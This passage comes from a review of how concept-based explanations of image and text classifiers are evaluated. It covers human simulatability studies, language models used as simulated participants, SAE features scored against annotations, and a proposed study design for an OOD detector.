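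| Explanation | Share of the concepts present that people found | Median time per image | Outputs predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

The researchers chose images for which ticking every concept correctly would always give the right output, so every wrong output came from mistakes in recognising concepts. People spent about 1.4 seconds on each concept when there were 32, compared with 2.2 seconds when there were eight.

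The concepts had little or no advantage over example images. Eight concepts led by 4.8 percentage points, but that lead is smaller than its standard error, which is roughly 7 points if the four groups were about equally large.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend at most 32 concepts per explanation. The evidence for that number is mostly about preference, as 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% preferred 64. Accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts, and nobody did the ticking task with more than 32.

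The detector method of Choi and colleagues learns 100 concepts, about three times the recommended maximum for what a person sees at once, but its explanations show only the five most important for the predicted class. The high detection completeness is for all 100 concepts together, so the five shown may omit whatever made the detector flag a particular image. They may also be harder to understand than five concepts from the user study, because those already had names such as "bed", while discovered concepts start out as unnamed patches.

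### Language models as participants

In *ConSim* (2025), Poché, Jacovi and colleagues replaced people with language models in simulatability experiments on text classifiers, such as one that inferred people's professions from short biographies. GPT-4o-mini read a description of the task, the important concepts for each class and, in some versions, example texts with the classifier's predictions. It then predicted the classifier's outputs for new texts. Running all 24,560 experimental settings cost about $7, whereas a single *HIVE* study with 50 people cost $70.

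Concepts from NMF helped the most, and those from SAEs and independent component analysis tied for second. PCA did worse than no explanation. Two Gemini models produced similar rankings.

Agreement between language models does not show that people would agree with them. Poché and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models' results correlated strongly with people's, but acknowledge they have no proof that people would rank the methods the same way. Some indirect support comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose participants also matched image regions to NMF concepts much more accurately than to PCA concepts. However, that comparison covers only one pair of methods, and the task was different and used images instead of text.

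A more serious problem is that the language model may ignore the explanation. When GPT-4o-mini could see the real class names, explanations made no clear difference. It could read a biography, conclude that the person was a surgeon and assume that the classifier would agree. The researchers therefore replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0", and explanations then clearly helped.

A follow-up, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026), examined both versions. It tested four smaller language models on sets of texts where the classifier had labelled exactly half correctly, so always giving the true label would match the classifier 50% of the time. Language models that had seen only the task description and the class names matched it more than 70% of the time on several datasets. To reach 70%, they had to give the same wrong label as the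 classifier on at least 40% of the texts it got wrong, without having seen any of its predictions.

The quality of the concepts mattered surprisingly little. For the class "dentist", one method supplied words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", and another supplied "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the class. Yet both methods scored 0.712 on the set of professions that included dentists. Explanations made more difference when the classes, such as anger and annoyance, were hard to tell apart.

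Hiding the class names caused a different error. Poché and colleagues added a deliberately useless explanation in which each concept was just the name of a class. The language model saw that "Class_0" went with "surgeon", which revealed the hidden label but nothing about how the classifier worked. This explanation beat every real method, so a concept set can rank high in such a test by identifying the classes rather than explaining the classifier.

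The follow-up used language models with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning. More capable models might make better use of explanations, but they would also solve the task better without explanations. Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the classifier's errors and always testing a baseline that leaks the labels. Both would improve studies with people too.

### Scoring features against annotations

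Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) also don't use simulated users in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They check whether SAE features correspond to properties that people have already labelled, namely 312 attributes of birds and 80 kinds of objects in everyday photographs.

For each property, they look for the feature that best picks out the images with that property, as measured by the F1 score. This score combines precision (the share of images activating the feature that have the property) with recall (the share of images with the property that activate the feature). An SAE may split a property among several features, so they add as many as two more features to cover images the first one missed.

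Suppose 10 of 100 birds have a striped belly, and a feature is active for five of them and no other birds. Precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, so the F1 score is 0.67. A second feature is active for four of the remaining five and for one bird without stripes. Together, the features are active for 10 birds, nine of them striped, and the F1 score rises to 0.9.

A feature can match a property only because the two usually occur together. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image editor to create pairs of photographs that differ in one property, such as a plain or a spotted breast. They measure

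$$\text{score} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether any feature matched to the added property is active, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed property. If the features for "spotted" switch on in 30% of pairs and off in 5%, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.25. If those for "plain" switch off in 40% and on in 10%, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.30, and the score is 0.55.

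Both measures fell clearly when the researchers replaced trained SAEs with untrained ones. Some existing measures of interpretability barely changed, and one was higher for the untrained SAE, so it can't be measuring whether the features mean anything to people.

Larger dictionaries gave mixed results. For top-$k$ SAEs on bird photographs, the match with annotations improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked at a smaller size and then dropped sharply. This calls for caution about the detectors' SAEs, which have 2,048 features in SAID and 7,680 in the detector of Oh and colleagues. But those SAEs were trained on ImageNet, which is much larger than the benchmark's two datasets, so their best size may differ.

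No participants judged the features, so we don't know how closely the scores match what people would see in them. The benchmark also cannot give credit for a clear concept that is missing from the annotations. For example, a feature that responded to the green inset in endoscopy images would get no credit for it if the annotations listed only anatomical landmarks.

Building the benchmark showed why human checks still matter. An automatic classifier approved 2,504 photographs edited to remove an object. The researchers then looked at these photographs and rejected 36%, mostly because part of the object was still there. SAID's test of its feature labels had no human check.

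### Testing people on a detector

Choi and colleagues did not run a human study, although they call one "the ultimate way to evaluate the effectiveness of explanations". They argue that such a study would be harder to do for a detector than for a classifier. Someone who knows what a dolphin looks like can guess which concepts should support the label "dolphin" and compare that guess with the explanation. To judge whether a detector was right to flag an image, the person needs to know what counts as normal, which depends on the entire training distribution, and a study can show only a few examples from it. If participants did badly, the explanation might be poor, or they might have formed the wrong idea of what was normal.

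The argument is weaker for the explanations that Choi and colleagues actually provide. These compare an image with the average concept scores of one predicted class, so the user needs to know which scores are normal for collies, not for all 50 kinds of animals. The chart already shows the average. It doesn't show how much normal collies vary, but adding a range that covers most of them would be easy.

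In a simulatability experiment, participants would predict the detector's decisions, so nobody would have to decide what counts as normal. One group could study images labelled "collie" with the detector's decisions, and a second group could study the same material with concept charts added. Both would then predict the detector's decisions for new images. A third group could see the detector's score instead of the charts, to test whether the concepts add anything to that single number.

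The results would depend heavily on the choice of test images. Suppose a detector accepts 95% of ID images and 25% of OOD ones. With equal numbers of both, a participant who ignored the detector and just recognised which images were OOD would predict 85% of its decisions. The language models took this same shortcut. If the test instead used equal numbers of accepted ID, flagged ID, accepted OOD and flagged OOD images, the shortcut would work only half the time.

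Participants could also sort the detector's errors by cause. Choi and colleagues report that the most common cause is a mistake by the classifier, as when it labels a horse "collie" and the detector flags the image. Since the true labels are available, researchers could check whether people can tell a familiar animal with the wrong label from an unfamiliar one. Participants would easily recognize a horse, so this test would need images they cannot identify at sight, such as the bird species in *HIVE* or medical scans. It should also include errors with other causes. Choi and colleagues hope explanations will show that some errors are "understandable mistakes", but the *HIVE* results suggest that people may find almost any mistake understandable once it comes with an explanation.

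The original argument is still partly right, because OOD images can differ from the training data in endless ways. The test should therefore include kinds that were absent from the learning phase, especially ones that resemble the known classes. The fox experiment gives some reason to expect that concepts will help least with these.
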